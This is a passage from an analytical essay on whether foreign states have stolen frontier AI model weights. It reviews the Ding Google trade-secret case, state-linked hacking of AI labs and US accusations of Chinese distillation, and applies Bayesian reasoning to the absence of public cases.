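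The documents described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The department does not list model weights among the secrets. Two thousand pages of plain text take up about six megabytes, and even with many diagrams they would be far smaller than a terabyte of weights. Ding's case supports RAND's worry about insiders, since he took valuable documents over eleven months, but it does not show whether anyone could get a leading model's weights out of Google.

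The case also does not prove that a state was involved, though at first it seemed to. In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, a crime that requires the thief to intend or know that a foreign government will benefit. Prosecutors pointed to his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international level of computing power. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyer argued that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

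On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions and upheld the seven for theft. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government or that Ding meant to give officials the secrets. At most, Ding had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the ruling describes the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", a description that does not fit an OC4 operation.

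On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing his conviction.

After a long investigation and an 11-day trial, prosecutors could not prove a link to a state in the best-documented theft of AI secrets from a frontier laboratory. The acquittal does not prove that the Chinese government had no interest in the files, because prosecutors must meet a high standard and an intelligence service might have approached Ding later. People who still cite the case as an example of state theft are relying on the indictment and the first verdict.

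The sanctions that followed don't establish that a state was involved. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities, which China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) identifies as Ding's company, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates. The law behind the sanctions covers anyone who takes part in, or benefits from, a significant theft of American trade secrets, even if the beneficiary isn't a government.

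### Attempts by hackers linked to states

In October 2024, OpenAI disclosed the clearest known attempt to hack an AI laboratory. It said a suspected Chinese group had posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and emailed malware to employees, but that its filters had blocked the messages before they reached work inboxes. The emails are good evidence that someone wanted access to OpenAI's systems. They do not show whether the hackers were after weights, research, customers' conversations or information about how OpenAI tracks hackers.

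Google's security researchers published a wider account in September 2026. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) describes a suspected Chinese espionage group that had targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America. *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* (Morris) adds that one group, which Google has tracked since 2023, had also targeted proprietary AI research. China's embassy rejected the allegations. "AI research" is a broad term that covers targets as different as Anthropic and a university laboratory that studies medical images.

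The security company CrowdStrike reported in June 2026 that hackers linked to China carried out more than 58 per cent of targeted state intrusions against technology companies. According to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP*, the company described AI capabilities as "likely high-value targets". The Washington Times (2026) went further, reporting that Chinese hackers were increasing attacks aimed at stealing advanced AI. The 58 per cent figure is China's share of the state attacks CrowdStrike identified, so it could rise without any increase in attacks on AI laboratories. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such attacks.

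These reports strengthen the claim that states intend to steal AI technology, for which neither 2024 report offered evidence. They offer much weaker evidence about weights, because none of them names a stolen model or describes an attacker looking for one.

### What the distillation accusations confirm

Distillation, one of RAND's 38 attack vectors, trains a new model to imitate another model's answers. The new model has different weights and often a different architecture, and the original weights never leave their owner's servers.

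OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had just drawn wide attention. In April 2026, a White House memo accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. That July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had built "a sophisticated internal platform" for distilling American models, according to Lawfare.

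The most detailed official accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The agencies write that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, using ordinary customer connections, shared subscriptions and a grey market of intermediaries that hid who was asking. All of this text was answers that the American companies' own systems had sent out. A billion tokens is only four or five gigabytes of text, far less than a terabyte of weights.

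In their executive summary, the agencies do not accuse anyone of taking weights. They write that the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", a weaker charge than saying the government ordered or ran them. If the advisory is right, it confirms that Chinese companies badly wanted the abilities of American models and were willing to break the terms of service to get them, but not that the Chinese state stole a model.

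Some details in the advisory also need correcting. The agencies list Claude 3.7 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, a month after R1 came out. DeepSeek later updated both of its models, which may explain the mismatch. The list also includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, although the agencies say the period in question ended in mid-2025. These errors don't refute the main accusation, but they suggest that nobody carefully checked the list against the models' release dates.

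It is also unclear how well the campaigns worked. The agencies believe that distillation greatly shortened the companies' development time and cut their costs. Just Security cautions that outsiders can hardly measure how much any one campaign adds, because the benefit depends on which skill is copied and how the company uses the data. RAND's experts gave distillation a score of only 2 for ordinary state operations. The advisory shows that large companies can collect the answers, but it doesn't show whether the resulting models were close enough to the originals to prove that score too low.

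The accusations are slight evidence against the claim that the six companies themselves had stolen weights. A company with a stolen copy of Claude could generate unlimited answers on its own machines, without paying for subscriptions or worrying that Anthropic would cut it off. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, and companies that depended on buying answers through intermediaries probably did not have the current weights of the models they were questioning. An intelligence service might have had the weights without sharing them, so the accusations are much weaker evidence about the Chinese state than about the six companies.

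### RAND's argument from secrecy

RAND's national security specialists explained the lack of known cases by saying that the great majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. If so, anyone who counts only public cases will underestimate how common such operations are.

The explanation is plausible, but it may not apply equally to weights. Officials tend to know most about operations by their own government and its allies, which stay secret as long as the victim doesn't notice or doesn't disclose them. If China stole weights from an American company, the people who might reveal it would be the company's staff, American investigators and journalists. Their record of keeping secrets could be better or worse than that of the officials.

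Nevo also told Rodriguez and Harris that states have sometimes failed to get information they wanted. We can't infer how many operations succeeded from an official's statement that most remain secret.

### How much should silence change the estimate?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much the lack of a known case should lower the estimated chance of theft, given that a theft could have stayed secret. The calculation uses *p*, the chance that a state has stolen frontier weights, judged before considering whether any case is public, and *d*, the chance that such a theft would have become public by now.

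Silence can arise in two ways. Either no theft happened, which has probability 1 − *p*, or a theft happened and stayed secret, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*). Together these come to 1 − *pd*. The chance of a theft, given the silence, is the second possibility's share of the total:

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

| Estimate before considering the silence | If *d* = 20% | If *d* = 50% | If *d* = 80% |
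|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 8% |
| 60% | 55% | 43% | 23% |

If no theft is publicly known, someone who starts with a 30 per cent estimate that one has happened should lower it only slightly if four thefts in five stay secret, but to 8 per cent if four in five become public. RAND's specialists give a reason to think that *d*, the share of thefts that become public, is low. If it is, the absence of a known theft is weak evidence that none has happened.

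The result is always lower than the starting estimate *p* as long as *d* is above zero and *p* is short of certainty, and it equals *p* if *d* is zero. The calculation is therefore not an argument that a theft has happened. Support for a high *p* has to come from elsewhere, such as evidence of what states can do, what they want and how well laboratories guard themselves.

The specialists' testimony provides one valid reason to raise *p*. An analyst who knows of ten successful state operations of some kind, and learns that only one in five becomes public, should estimate that there have been about fifty. If the analyst had based *p* on the ten, it was too low. This correction comes entirely from the testimony about other operations, not from the lack of a known theft of weights.

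A lack of public evidence counts more strongly against repeated theft than against a single theft. If each theft has a 20 per cent chance of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance that ten thefts all stay secret is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. With no public evidence, an initial estimate of 30 per cent that ten such thefts had happened would fall to about 4 per cent, while the same estimate for a single theft would fall to about 26 per cent. This counts against Edouard Harris's statement that American laboratories' work was "being stolen on a routine basis", if he meant weights. But the chances of disclosure may not be independent, since a government that decides to hide one theft may hide them all. In that case, ten thefts would be little more likely to produce public evidence than one.

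### How likely is a theft to become public?

Nobody has measured *d*. It equals the chance that someone notices the theft multiplied by the chance that the news then becomes public. If each chance is 50 per cent, *d* is 25 per cent.

The chance of noticing a theft depends on the laboratory. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, writes that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts both below it. The reviewers warned of catastrophic misuse *if* someone stole the models. Weak defences make a theft more likely to succeed and probably less likely to be noticed, so silence from a poorly secured laboratory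 is weaker evidence that no theft occurred.

Since December 2023, US rules have required publicly traded companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding it is material. The attorney general can allow a delay for national security reasons, and labs that are not publicly traded have no such duty. OpenAI did not tell the public or the FBI about its 2023 breach, which the press revealed more than a year later.

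The US government's behaviour in 2026 suggests that *d* may have risen. Officials prosecuted Ding, sanctioned his backers, and named the Chinese companies they accused of distillation and the models involved. The White House has also promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. A government this eager to publicise Chinese copying would have an obvious reason to publicise the theft of a model. It might still hold back to protect a source or spare an American company embarrassment, so this evidence is not conclusive.

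*d* also rises with time. If a secret theft has a 10 per cent chance of coming out each year, *d* is 27 per cent after three years and 65 per cent after ten. An initial estimate of 30 per cent would fall to 24 per cent after three years of silence and to 13 per cent after ten. The delay can vary widely, as early nuclear espionage shows. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall both gave the Soviet Union secrets from Los Alamos, where the United States built the first atomic bombs. Fuchs confessed in 1950. The public learned about Hall only in the mid-1990s, after the NSA began to release Soviet messages that American codebreakers had read half a century earlier.

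### The model that did not appear

The same reasoning applies to the laboratory security official who, in Gladstone's second-hand account, was not worried about theft because no Chinese model resembling the laboratory's work had appeared. The Harris brothers objected that a thief need not show what it has stolen. Here, *d* is the chance that a theft would lead to a recognisable model in public. The objection is a reason to set *d* low, which makes the absence of such a model weaker evidence against theft, but still some evidence.

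How much the absence of a matching model lowers the chance of theft depends on who the thief would be. A company that wants customers has to release something, while an army or an intelligence service can use a stolen model in private for years. For example, an official might start with a 15 per cent chance that a company has stolen the weights and a 15 per cent chance that an intelligence service has. The official might also think that the company would reveal itself 60 per cent of the time and the intelligence service never would. If no matching model appears, the chance that a company stole the weights falls to about 7 per cent. The chance that an intelligence service did rises slightly, to 16 per cent, because theft by a company has become less likely. The total chance of theft falls from 30 to 23 per cent.

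Even if a company released a stolen model, the owner might not recognise it from its answers alone, because distillation and independent work can produce similar ones. Published weights are a better test. Light retraining changes most of a model's weights only slightly, so a laboratory could detect a simple copy by comparing a Chinese company's published file with its own. In July 2026 Moonshot promised to publish the weights of its new Kimi K3 model, one of the models that the American agencies say it trained on Claude's answers. Publishing the weights would carry a large risk of detection for a company that had merely relabelled a stolen model.

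If the Harris brothers, or anyone else, treat a matching Chinese model as a sign of theft, they must also treat the absence of one as at least a small sign that no theft occurred. This is because a person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Suppose a security chief puts the chance of theft at 30 per cent and the chance that a matching model appears at 20 per cent, and would raise the estimate of theft to 50 per cent if one appeared. If none appears, that estimate has to fall to 25 per cent, because 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 25 = 30.

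### How outsiders can check secret knowledge

A claim that rests on secret knowledge is more credible if its supporters can say what would count against it. The claim that states were regularly stealing weights would be weaker if a thorough search of several laboratories' transfer records found no unexplained movement of large files. Investigators would have to allow for records that the laboratory never kept or that an intruder deleted. The claim would also be weaker if a leaked or captured archive from a foreign hacking unit listed its targets and results and included no AI laboratory. One unit's archive would not show what the whole state had done, but several such archives would be stronger evidence. If supporters would treat every such result as further proof of the thieves' skill, no evidence could show them that they were wrong.

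Later disclosure has confirmed some claims about secret abilities. Nevo cited differential cryptanalysis, a powerful code-breaking method that academic researchers discovered in the late 1980s, to show that intelligence agencies were historically far ahead of the public. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had helped design a widely used American encryption standard at IBM, revealed that his team had known of the method in 1974 and had kept quiet about it after discussions with the NSA. The agency was therefore at least a decade and a half ahead of the published research. Outsiders suspected the NSA of weakening the standard for much of that time, but its designers had secretly strengthened it against this attack.

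Legislators have also found secret claims to be wrong. In 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee compared the government's 2002 assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes with the intelligence behind it and concluded that most of the major judgements were overstated or unsupported. The committee could make this comparison because its members and staff had access to the classified reports, and it then published much of what it found.

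The same committee could examine the theft of AI weights without exposing a source or a laboratory. It could ask the intelligence agencies whether they have confirmed that any foreign state has obtained a frontier model's weights, and publish the answer with its date. It could also ask how many of the secret operations that inform testimony like that of RAND's specialists succeeded, how many failed, and how many targeted private companies.
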